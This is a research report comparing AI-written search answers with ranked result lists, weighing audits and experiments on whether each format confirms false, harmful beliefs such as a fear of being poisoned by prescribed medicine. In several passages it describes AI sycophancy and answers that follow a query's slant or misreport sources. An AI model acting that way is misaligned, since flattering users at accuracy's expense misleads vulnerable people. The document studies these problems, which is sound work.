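# Single AI answers and ranked search results: which does more to confirm harmful beliefs

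## How a ranked list and a single answer differ

For most of the web's history, search engines responded to a query with a ranked list of web pages, ordered by estimated relevance, and the reader chose which to open. Many people now get a single answer alongside the list or instead of it. A single answer is one piece of text that responds to the question, with or without links to its sources, such as a summary at the top of Google's results page or a message from a chat assistant like ChatGPT. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes this as a move from navigation, where people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read one answer "delivered in one voice".

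The move from ranked lists to single answers matters most for people who already believe something false and dangerous and look for support. Some researchers think a single answer confirms such beliefs more strongly than a list could. Others reply that lists have always confirmed them, because people open the links they like. Still others think a direct answer can correct a false belief that a page of links would leave unchanged. Knowing how each format is produced helps in judging between these views.

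### From a query to a list

Much of the work behind a ranked list happens before anyone searches. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Programs called crawlers visit web pages and download their text, images and video. Google then analyses this material and stores it in an index, a very large database. When someone enters a query, the system finds indexed pages that match it and ranks them by relevance and factors such as the user's location and device.

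A ranked list shows the reader only a title, a link and a short preview of each page, and the reader uses these to decide which pages to open. For an experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built a small search engine that showed each article's title and first 200 characters, roughly two sentences. Ranking orders the pages but does not reconcile them. If the third result contradicts the first, both stay on the screen, and the reader has to notice the contradiction.

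### From a query to an answer

A single answer often starts with the same ranking systems as a ranked list. In the method Google calls retrieval-augmented generation, those systems fetch relevant pages, and a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) writes a reply with links, using information selected from the pages. Often the model first generates further searches of its own, a step called "query fan-out". In Google's example, when a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

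A single AI answer can draw on sites missing from the first page of search results, so it is not quite a condensed version of the list. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of Google's machine-written summaries in March and April 2026 and compared the sites they cited with the first page of results for the same queries. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. A chat assistant can also answer from what the model learned in training without fetching any pages, which leaves the reader no source pages to open.

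Two hybrids fall between the plain list and the chat assistant. The older is the featured snippet, a passage copied from one web page and boxed above the other results. Google introduced it in January 2014 and, according to its help page, shows one when a passage on some page can answer the question. The words still come from one identifiable source. Under Google's rules, a snippet should not contradict well-established medical or scientific consensus, but this rule does not apply to the ordinary results below it.

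The newer hybrid is the AI overview, which Google launched in 2024. It is a machine-written summary of several sources that sits above the search results. Users cannot turn it off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after each search they can choose a filter that shows only links. Not every query gets an overview. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google says it tries to keep overviews off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and sets a higher bar for sources on health and money. Xu and colleagues point out that Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders can only infer them by running queries and counting how often overviews appear.

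A chat assistant also takes earlier turns into account. If someone asks Google's AI Mode, a chat assistant inside its search engine, to compare cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?", the answer is about cats and dogs. Overviews and chat are becoming harder to tell apart. On a phone, typing a follow-up question under an overview opens AI Mode with the original search carried over, so a person can move from a list to a summary to a conversation without leaving the page. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had joined overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

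### One question in four formats

Suppose a person is wrongly convinced that a medicine their doctor prescribed is poisoning them. The medicine has ordinary side effects, and they would become seriously ill without it. They type a request for proof that it is poisoning them. The replies below are invented examples of what each format can produce.

The ranked list might include the manufacturer's leaflet, a health service page on side effects, a forum thread where a stranger tells much the same story, a page from a law firm looking for clients, and a news report about a contaminated batch of a different drug. A featured snippet might show one paragraph from one of these pages, perhaps the signs of an overdose. A frightened reader could recognise several of those signs in themselves.

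An AI overview might explain in a few sentences that the medicine is safe at the prescribed dose, list the common side effects and suggest calling a pharmacist. It might instead follow the wording of the query and open with the ways the drug can be toxic. Google might also show no overview if its systems class the query as too sensitive.

The chat assistant could do any of this, and then the person writes back that they have a metallic taste in the mouth and that their doctor brushed them off. The next reply has to address the person's story instead of a search term. It can explain the taste as a known side effect or treat it as one more piece of evidence.

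### Three differences that often get run together

**Who selects the sources.** With a list, the search engine decides which pages to show and the reader decides which to open. With a single answer, the system makes both choices, although the reader can still follow the links afterwards. Which is better depends on whether the reader or the system would choose better sources. People tend to seek and favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), so the person in the example may go straight to the forum thread and never open the leaflet. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a written synthesis could help by exposing people to material they would have skipped. A badly chosen set of sources does the opposite, and the reader is less likely to notice.

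A ranked list shows disagreement between sources crudely, through conflicting titles, while a written answer shows it only if the model includes it. Google designed AI Mode to avoid taking sides on disputed topics, but warns that its responses may lean one way if most web content on a topic does. It also warns that an attempt at neutrality can make two things look comparable when they are not. In the medicine example, a reply could hide a real dispute about a rare side effect, or present a forum rumour and a clinical trial as equally credible. In the audit by Aral and colleagues, AI results were less varied than traditional ones in every category of query.

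**A chat assistant responds to the user's own words over several turns.** The user can object, add details and keep arguing, and each later reply builds on what came before. These exchanges can correct a misunderstanding, but they can also lead to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Within a single query, every format reacts to wording. Google gives the example of asking why an iguana is a good pet and why it isn't, which may bring different replies in both AI Mode and ordinary search. A confirming query, one worded to favour the asker's existing view, is therefore a problem for lists too.

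These differences can occur separately. When a user reads an overview and asks nothing further, a machine has selected and blended the sources, but there has been no conversation. An assistant that returned ten links without comment would leave disagreement between the sources visible and still take account of what the user had said earlier.

Experiments seldom test these differences separately. Sharma and colleagues partly did so by giving their list and their chat assistant the same 47 documents on each topic, with nearly equal numbers for and against. But the assistant also picked the passages, merged them and answered follow-ups, while participants using the list had to do this work themselves. If the two groups end up with different opinions, the design doesn't show which of these features was responsible. The researchers also tested a version of the assistant that linked to its sources,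 and comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the links fairly cleanly.

### Harmful beliefs and validation

In this report, a harmful belief is one that is false or badly supported and also likely to hurt the holder or others if someone acts on it. This excludes the many false beliefs that hurt nobody and the many alarming ones that are true. The belief about the medicine qualifies because a person who acts on it stops taking something they need.

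Validation is a response that gives a person more confidence in a belief they already hold, whether or not evidence supports that belief. This definition depends on the response's effect, so a page of links can validate a belief without expressing agreement.

This makes validation different from informing, though one sentence can do both. "Nausea is a common side effect" can ease one reader's suspicion by explaining the nausea, while another reader takes it as an admission that the drug does damage and becomes surer of being poisoned. Sympathy, such as "that sounds frightening", responds to the fear without judging the claim. But someone who badly wants an ally may hear sympathy as agreement, so a careful reply would probably need to make the difference clear.

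Agreeing with a true belief is also validation, because it raises confidence, but it is harmless and often useful. If the pharmacy had handed over the wrong tablets, an assistant would be right to take the suspicion seriously. A remedy that made the system contradict everyone who suspected a problem with their medicine would fail the patients whose suspicions were correct.

Researchers look for effects on strength of belief, trust, checking and action. Strength of belief is the most direct measure. Sharma and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitude before and after searching, on a six-point scale with no neutral middle. Trust is how much people believe what they read. Checking is whether they look any further. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* by recording what 900 American adults did after each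 Google search over a month. Action, in the example, is whether the person stops taking the tablets. These effects need not occur together. Someone can trust an answer without changing their mind, or become more certain of the poisoning and still take the evening dose.

### How often people meet an AI overview

The best evidence on the spread of AI overviews is the audit by Aral and colleagues, who ran the same 12,000 queries in 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. Because the queries stayed the same, any change had to come from Google rather than from what people searched for. Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 in 2025, though not in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. Google's help page has since added Turkey to its list of countries, but not France. In the United States, the share of queries that produced an overview rose from 42% to 67%. Worldwide, 58% of health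 queries produced one in 2025, and the share for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66%.

Newer counts vary widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives estimates from two web-analytics firms, Similarweb and Semrush. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) includes a test on ORCAS, a public collection of real users' queries, and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used about 500 test queries in each language.

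| Source | Queries | Share with an AI overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Real searches by US adults, March 2025 | 18% |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | ORCAS queries | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries, March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Search Engine Roundtable | Analytics firms' data, July 2026 | about 43% (Similarweb), 48% (Semrush) |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | English test queries on Google | 97.0% |

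Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of queries. Half of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran were about sport. In their data, queries phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. The 18% from Chapekis and colleagues is based on searches people actually made, but it is out of date. According to Similarweb, the share has since risen from about 15% to 43%. A little under half seems the most reasonable current estimate for everyday searching.

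For the person with the medicine, the phrasing of the search matters more than the average rate of written answers. Typing only the drug's name may well bring up a plain list, while asking "can this medicine poison me?" is much more likely to bring up a written answer, unless Google's safeguards prevent it. Of the 35 trending queries that began with "can", 34 produced an overview.

Google's AI Overviews reach more than 2.5 billion people a month as of June 2026, by Google's count, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google's conversational tools are catching up. AI Mode has passed a billion monthly users, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) also reports a billion for the separate Gemini app. Google said in its *Q4 earnings call* that AI Mode queries are three times as long as traditional searches,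 which leaves users more room to include their own views. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode made up 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data in October, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

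## The case that a single answer strengthens harmful beliefs

Researchers who worry about single answers mostly focus on what happens to people's judgement when they no longer have to choose between sources. With a ranked list, as Xu and colleagues put it, "users chose what to read and whom to trust". Aral and colleagues accept that every information system is sometimes wrong, but they warn that AI search can be "persuasively, confidently, and selectively wrong", in a fluent reply that hides how uncertain the matter is. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, add that two people can ask different systems the same question, get replies built from different sources, and never find out. They named the problem after the filter bubble, the older idea that personalised feeds cut people off from other views.

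Aral and colleagues repeat examples that the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public published in 2024. A Google search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" returned an AI-written list that followed the slant of the query, giving benefits such as better mood and concentration. Another AI result incorrectly stated that women who had an abortion were four times as likely to develop an infection, when the study behind it had found the higher risk in women who decided against one.

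Put together, these worries make an argument with four premises:

1. A single answer carries fewer viewpoints than a list of pages.
2. Readers seldom look past it.
3. A conversational question reveals what the asker believes, so the system can fit its answer to that belief.
4. People hear one voice as a verdict, where they would hear ten pages as ten opinions.

An answer has more influence when it offers few viewpoints, sounds authoritative and is rarely checked, whether or not it is right. Only the premise that answers are fitted to the asker explains why this influence should favour a harmful belief. If someone thinks a prescribed medicine is poisoning them, a narrow, confident reply that the tablets are safe would probably help them, even if they never checked it. The case therefore depends on answers that favour the asker's existing belief or are wrong often enough to matter.

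Researchers can count sources and clicks more easily than they can measure persuasion, so the first two premises have the most direct evidence.

### How much variety an answer carries

The largest count comes from Aral and colleagues, whose audit covered about 2.8 million searches. To measure variety, they divided each AI overview into sentences or bullet points, and each results page into the preview texts under the links. A language model turned every piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variety score is the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs of pieces a and b. The cosine is 1 when two pieces have the same representation and lower when they have less in common, so a page of near-identical statements scores close to 0.

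Overviews scored lower on every topic. The difference might have reflected style, since an overview has one author and a results page has many, so the team used a program to paraphrase about a quarter of the material, including both overviews and previews. The gap grew after this change, and it remained when the team switched to a newer model for representing meaning.

This is good evidence that an overview covers a narrower range of content than a page of previews, but weaker evidence that it presents fewer viewpoints, because the score reflects distance in meaning rather than disagreement. "The drug is toxic at this dose" and "the drug is not toxic at this dose" may be close by this measure because they share a subject and nearly all their words. An overview that sets out both sides of a dispute could score lower than ten links that repeat one error in different contexts.

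Google shows its AI overview above the search results, so readers can still scroll down to other pages. How many viewpoints they miss therefore depends heavily on whether they stop at the overview. A chat assistant usually shows no list of results below its answer.

Huang and colleagues looked at sources instead. They took 11,000 questions people had typed into Google, mostly around 2018, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They compared Google's ordinary results, its AI overviews, and answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, with and without web search. For each system that cited sources, they listed the 100 sites it cited most.

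The sites used by GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped only 25% with ordinary Google results and 24% with Google's overviews. The measure divides the number of sites two lists share by the number of different sites on the two lists combined, so 25% means that about 40 of the 100 sites on each list matched. Google's overviews and its ordinary results overlapped by 68%, or about 81 sites. The claim that AI search uses different sites from ordinary search fits this one small model much better than the overviews that most people see.

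Using different sources does not necessarily mean presenting fewer viewpoints, and it matters which ones are left out. GPT-4o-mini cited a median of three sources per answer, while a results page has nine or ten. Social media and forums made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% in ordinary search, and it relied much more on encyclopedias. That range is certainly narrower, but for the person with the medicine, it probably excludes the forum thread in which a stranger tells the same frightening story.

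The citations under an answer can also make it look more broadly sourced than it is. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into separate statements and estimated how far each cited page supported them. In Google's overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below. A page full of warnings about a drug would probably count as negative. An answer that left it out might calm a reader with a groundless fear or deprive another reader of a warning they needed. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* found that, in Chinese-language searches, Baidu's overviews drew on a much more concentrated set of sites than Google's, and that showing several references did not guarantee a broad range of sources.

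Audits differ on whether AI answers favour big sites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results did, and to obscure sites less often. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 100 most common sites accounted for 57% of overview citations but 72% of first-page links. Half of those first-page links went to social media and similar platforms, which probably explains much of the concentration.

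One trial found that AI answers broadened what people read about. In late 2024, the *Washington Post* randomly assigned readers using its site search to see either ordinary results or the same results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the behaviour of 37,561 of these readers. The effective number of topics per reader, a measure of how varied someone's reading is, rose from 4.6 to 5.6.

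That gain depends on counting a displayed answer as something the person read. When the team counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how widely each person read. Someone can also read about many topics, such as housing, football and vaccines, and still see only one side of each. Lee and colleagues warn that summaries may leave out qualifications or obscure disagreement. Every answer also drew on a single newspaper's archive, which is a much safer source than the open web.

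### How credible the cited sites are

A narrow set of sources would matter less if the sources were good, but two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether they are. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than appeared in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1 and found that those cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of results.

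The two teams used different ratings. Aral's team used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates media outlets, and merged its medium and low classes into one "low" class. Those ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites. Xu's team used a finer score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings and covered 60% of the overview citations and 49% of the first-page links. But the choice of ratings can't fully explain the teams' different results, because the overviews still scored higher when Xu's team repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting.

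A better explanation is probably that the teams counted different things as the first page. Xu's team collected every link on it, about 32 per search. Half of these went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of overview citations. Facebook's main site scores 0.407, so links like these pull the average down. Aral's team appears to have used only the standard results, which have a title and preview text.

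Xu's team also tried two other rating schemes, which covered different sets of sites. The overviews' lead almost vanished on those sites, even under the original score. This suggests the lead comes from particular groups of sites, most likely social media, rather than from a general difference in quality.

Readers pay most attention to the top of the page, so position matters too. Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with different portions of the first page. The overview averages vary slightly because each row covers a somewhat different set of searches.

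| Links compared | Credibility of sites cited in overviews | Credibility of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Someone who opens only the top link would do slightly better with the list, but someone who reads further down the page would do worse. That brings the two audits' findings much closer together. The remaining disagreement may come from the queries, since half of the trending searches in Xu's sample were about sport, while most of Aral's queries came from collections of general questions. The audits were also about six months apart, and Google may have changed its systems in between.

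For health queries, the sites cited in overviews scored about 0.09 higher than those on the full first page. Social platforms made up 11% of overview citations and 27% of first-page links. These figures are rough because Xu's sample included only 74 health overviews, but they give little reason to think that overviews endanger people with false medical beliefs by citing worse sites than the first page does.

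### Whether the sources support the answer

An answer can cite good pages and misreport them. To test for this, Xu and colleagues had a language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 individual claims and check each one against the text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

About 11.0% of the claims lacked support: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that conflicted with each other. Although 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, fewer than 3% had support for less than half of their claims.

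The true rate is probably lower than 11.0%. The team did not collect the text of social media posts or videos, which may have supported some of the claims. Under the most generous assumption about those missing pages, the rate falls to about 5.3%. The team also counted weather forecasts as errors when the cited page had changed between the search and the check. However, the test measures only whether a claim has support, so an overview that accurately repeats a false claim from a page still passes.

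Health had the highest share of supported claims of the 19 categories, at 94.8%. Across the whole sample, a source's credibility had little to do with how accurately the overview reported it, so choosing better pages would not by itself prevent misreporting. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of several language models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from the cited sources. Overviews in 2026 look far more reliable than those models, although the two audits used different questions and methods.

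A worried reader also needs more than accurate reporting. Huang and colleagues describe an audit by Hu and colleagues of searches about baby care and pregnancy, in which Google's overviews and featured snippets disagreed with each other on 33% of queries and rarely included medical safeguards. A reply to the person with the medicine could list every side effect correctly but not mention that suddenly stopping the tablets could make that person seriously ill.

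Tone may mislead people as well. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's overviews. Words expressing certainty also declined across the three, but less steeply. This fits the worry that people treat a single answer as final. But the study compares AI answers only with one another, so it can't show that an overview is more confident than the pages it summarises.

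These audits have a more basic weakness as evidence about harmful beliefs. All three teams used everyday questions or trending searches, and none built a set of queries slanted towards a harmful belief. Their results therefore don't show whether the errors lean towards what a frightened or suspicious person already thinks. Errors that fell equally on both sides would sometimes weaken a harmful belief.

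### Whether readers look past the answer

A narrow or mistaken answer would do less damage if readers went on to other pages. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from Chapekis and colleagues. They studied 91,121 Google results pages that American volunteers visited in March 2025. The volunteers clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

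These figures show only an association, because Google doesn't show overviews at random. Longer queries and those phrased as questions are more likely to get one, and someone who asks how long to boil an egg may never have planned to open a page. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for query length and phrasing and for each person's habits, but they could not adjust for what each person wanted to know.

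Smaller measurement problems could also make the 1% figure slightly too high or too low. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a page with no overview that later had one. Pew also counted a click as coming from the overview if the link appeared in both the overview and the list, but checked only the first three links in each overview.

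Even with no overview, people clicked none of the listed results on about 85% of visits. Some searched again or went to another site, but on most visits people saw the list's varied sources only as titles and previews. Readers who open several pages and compare them are evidently uncommon, though critics of single answers sometimes assume that people use lists this way.

A randomised trial gives better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026) had about 1,000 people install a browser extension that tracked their searches for two weeks. According to PPC Land, one group saw Google as usual, a second had AI Overviews hidden and a third used AI Mode for every query. When overviews appeared, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. Xu and colleagues report from the same trial that searches ending without any click rose by about a third.

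Agarwal and Sen explained in ProMarket that the fall in clicks came mainly from overviews at the top of the page. Their exploratory results suggest that AI Mode may reduce clicks even further. People who saw overviews did not rate their searches as better or find information more easily than people whose overviews were hidden.

Two later reports, which may describe the same trial, give similar evidence. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, describes a field trial in which people who used only AI Mode for a week clicked through to websites 18.8 percentage points less often. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, discusses a paper by Wang, Gleason and colleagues whose title gives its main result: *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*.

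Wikipedia loses readers to AI overviews even though they cite it very often. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, according to Xu and colleagues. The fall is probably larger after searches that show an overview, since the traffic data included visits from other countries and other search engines.

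AI overviews sometimes give no references, so readers have no sources to open. Aral and colleagues found that overviews gave references for only 50% of queries about Covid, compared with 92% of queries on other subjects. Readers especially need sources on Covid because the pandemic produced so many dangerous rumours.

The *Washington Post* trial, however, shows that an AI answer doesn't always discourage people from reading further. Lee and colleagues found that clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on cited articles rose by 14 points and follow-up searches by 11. About 21% of searches ended the visit whether or not readers got AI answers, and readers who got them opened slightly more articles overall. People searching a newspaper's website have presumably come to read, which may explain why they behaved so differently from Google users.

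People may also take a question elsewhere. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Google's AI overviews benefited experience-based discussion on Reddit more than other discussion there, and that the arrival of the conversational AI Mode largely removed this advantage. That fits the idea that conversation keeps people with a single source. But for someone with a harmful belief, a forum full of people who share it might be worse than a single AI answer.

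A missing click is ambiguous. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither clicking nor leaving has a fixed meaning, because some people leave when they have what they need and others leave when they have given up. If the person with the medicine reads a correct explanation of the metallic taste and closes the browser, the search has succeeded without a click.

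None of these studies looked specifically at people who held a harmful belief, and someone who fears being poisoned may search for hours. A longer search won't necessarily bring them a different view, because follow-up questions go to the same assistant, and with search results they may open only the links that match their fear.

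## The case that ranked lists confirm harmful beliefs too

A page of links helps only readers who compare the results, and research from well before ChatGPT suggests that most don't. They favour the top results and prefer affirmative answers, and they often type queries that bring up pages agreeing with what they set out to check. On this view, people using ranked lists were already forming a single answer from the first few results that suited them.

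### Order alone can change opinions

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments in 2015, in a paper that Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee. For each of three experiments, they recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. The participants knew almost nothing about either candidate, so few already had a preference. They read short biographies and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results, six to a page, and voted again.

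Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed between groups. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson later repeated the experiment online with 2,100 Americans. During India's 2014 national election, they also ran a version with 2,150 undecided voters there, in which each ranking favoured one of three candidates.

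They measured the effect as (x′ − x)/x, where x is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before searching and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. This relative increase is larger than the change in vote share, so the table gives both.

| Experiment | People who saw biased rankings | Chose favoured candidate before | Chose favoured candidate after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
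| San Diego, first | 68 | 46% | 68% | 48.4% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 44% | 72% | 63.3% |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 44% | 60% | 36.7% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 50% | 69% | 37.1% |
| India | 2,150 | 34% | 37% | 10.6% |

The online American experiment shows most clearly how much the order of search results can influence people's choices. After searching, 70% of people chose Gillard when the ranking favoured her, compared with 33% when it favoured Abbott.

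The effect probably arises because people read from the top and stop early. Participants clicked higher results more often, stayed longer on those webpages, and spent most of their time on the first of the five pages of results. Many participants whose list opened with praise for Gillard would have stopped before they reached the case for Abbott.

Votes still shifted when the researchers moved one page favouring the other candidate near the top of the results, into fourth place in the second San Diego experiment and into third place in the third. People also became less likely to notice the bias. A quarter of participants in the first experiment showed some sign of noticing it, but nobody did in the third. Noticing didn't seem to protect people either. In the online American experiment, the 120 people who noticed the bias shifted at least as far as those who didn't.

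Voters who knew the candidates seemed harder to sway. The Indian voters knew theirs well, and their votes moved by less than four percentage points. Epstein and Robertson also give a relative increase of 19.8% for India, but that figure leaves out 56 people with "oppositional" responses, so 10.6% is fairer. Among the Americans online, people familiar with the candidates shifted about half as much as the others.

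The effect extends beyond elections. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same method with 1,137 Americans on artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. The share of people holding the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively in relative terms. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 50% to 63%. Another paper from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion, which is worrying for anyone who repeatedly searches about the same fear.

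But real search engines rarely order results so neatly from one side of a topic to the other, and these experiments mostly tested people who had not made up their minds. Epstein and Li excluded anyone who reported strong beliefs about the topic. The results show that a ranked list can give people an opinion, which is different from strengthening an existing belief.

### The pull of "yes"

Research on health searches is more relevant to harmful beliefs. In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), White, a researcher at Microsoft, studied yes-or-no medical questions. He surveyed searchers and had people label the answers in search results and their previews. He found that both search engines and searchers favor results that answer yes.

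Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Can You Tell Me?*. They gave each of 261 people one medical question to research: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether traction (stretching the spine) helps lower back pain, or whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Medical reviews support only melatonin. Some participants saw only a list of links. The rest also saw an AI overview that the researchers set up to give the wrong answer, and some of them also had a chatbot that coached them in checking sources.

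In all three groups, previews that said only "yes" were about twice as common as previews that said only "no", but about 93 of the first clicks after each query went to "yes" results and 3 to "no" results. If people had clicked in proportion to what was on the page, the split would have been roughly 64 to 32. Some of this gap may reflect rank, since the researchers did not adjust for the position of the "yes" results, or the faulty overview, which would also have said "yes" for two of the three questions. Participants answered the melatonin question correctly 89% of the time, but the antioxidants question only 42% of the time and the traction question only 33%.

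Some participants judged a treatment by how many of the results supported it. One said they could tell without clicking that most of the websites said the treatment helped. Critics of single answers expect people to treat ten pages as ten opinions, but this participant took them as a single conclusion.

The surplus of "yes" results has several likely causes. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, attribute it to both what is on the web and how ranking systems respond to the query. Clicks can make it worse. White explains in *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* that people's beliefs affect which results they choose, and that search engines that learn from those choices can end up with skewed rankings. A popular misconception could rise up the page because people who believe it keep clicking on results that repeat it.

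A preference for "yes" is not the same as confirmation bias, and most participants in the 2026 experiment knew little about their topic. Whether "yes" is harmful depends on the question, since it supports the fear of someone who asks "is this medicine poisoning me?" but reassures someone who asks "is this medicine safe?" The preference does the most damage when people include the harmful belief in the query, as frightened people may well do.

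For *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Eric Horvitz later measured people's views on medical treatments before, during and after a search. They found confirmation bias and anchoring, in which people move only part of the way from their initial view. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* adds that searching changed prior beliefs only slightly. This suggests that ranked lists do little to correct false medical beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence that they strengthen those beliefs.

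### Searching to check a false story

Guides to spotting misinformation often tell people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice on Americans in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. Participants read popular news articles, usually within three days of publication, and judged whether the main claim was true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

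In the first experiment, people who were encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true than people who were not. In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again, and belief in the false articles rose by about 7 points in each. Belief rose even when people searched three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and even for Covid stories in June 2020, when reliable outlets were covering the pandemic heavily.

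In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their rating to false. These before-and-after experiments had no group that rated the article twice without searching, so second thoughts may explain some of the changes. The first and fifth experiments avoid this weakness by comparing separate groups.

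The fifth experiment also helps explain the effect. The researchers required one group to search on Google and recorded the top ten results with a browser extension. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The rise was concentrated among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites. Searching made no difference for people who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers could not randomly assign good or bad results, so the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

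Aslett and colleagues explain the pattern with data voids, topics or phrases for which a search engine can find little credible material. Publishers of false stories use distinctive phrases and copy one another, while reliable outlets may never cover the claim. A reader who searches for the phrase then finds several pages that appear to back up the story. One article in the study warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches about that article, 63% of those containing "engineered famine" returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered" before it.

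About 9% of all queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap remained when the researchers excluded the original article from the results.

This is strong evidence that a query's wording shapes the results, but weaker evidence on whether people choose wording that fits their beliefs. People whose politics matched an article's slant were only slightly more likely to get unreliable results, and that difference could be due to chance. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline. Prior belief may matter more outside the news, and research on the "narrow search effect" examines that directly.

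Searching raised belief in true articles as well as false ones. The effect on true articles was particularly strong for those from low-quality outlets, where the increase in the fifth experiment was 23 points. People seem to count any matching coverage as confirmation, which works well when the story is true. Aslett and colleagues point out that the conspiracy movement QAnon urges people to "do the research" themselves. That advice may win converts to a movement built on false claims if the search leads into a data void.

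### Dylann Roof's search

In 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. In an online manifesto, he traced his radicalisation to a Google search for "black on White crime". He made the search during heavy news coverage of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer had shot dead. According to WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017), the first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group.

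Time magazine reported that the group was promoting what it called an epidemic of black-on-white crime. *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), from the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, quotes Roof as writing that he found "pages upon pages" of murders there and could not believe that the news was ignoring them.

Roof's search resembles the one for "engineered famine". He used a loaded phrase that an extremist group had adopted, and by his account the list of results led him to that group without any written answer. He believed he had discovered something the news had kept from him.

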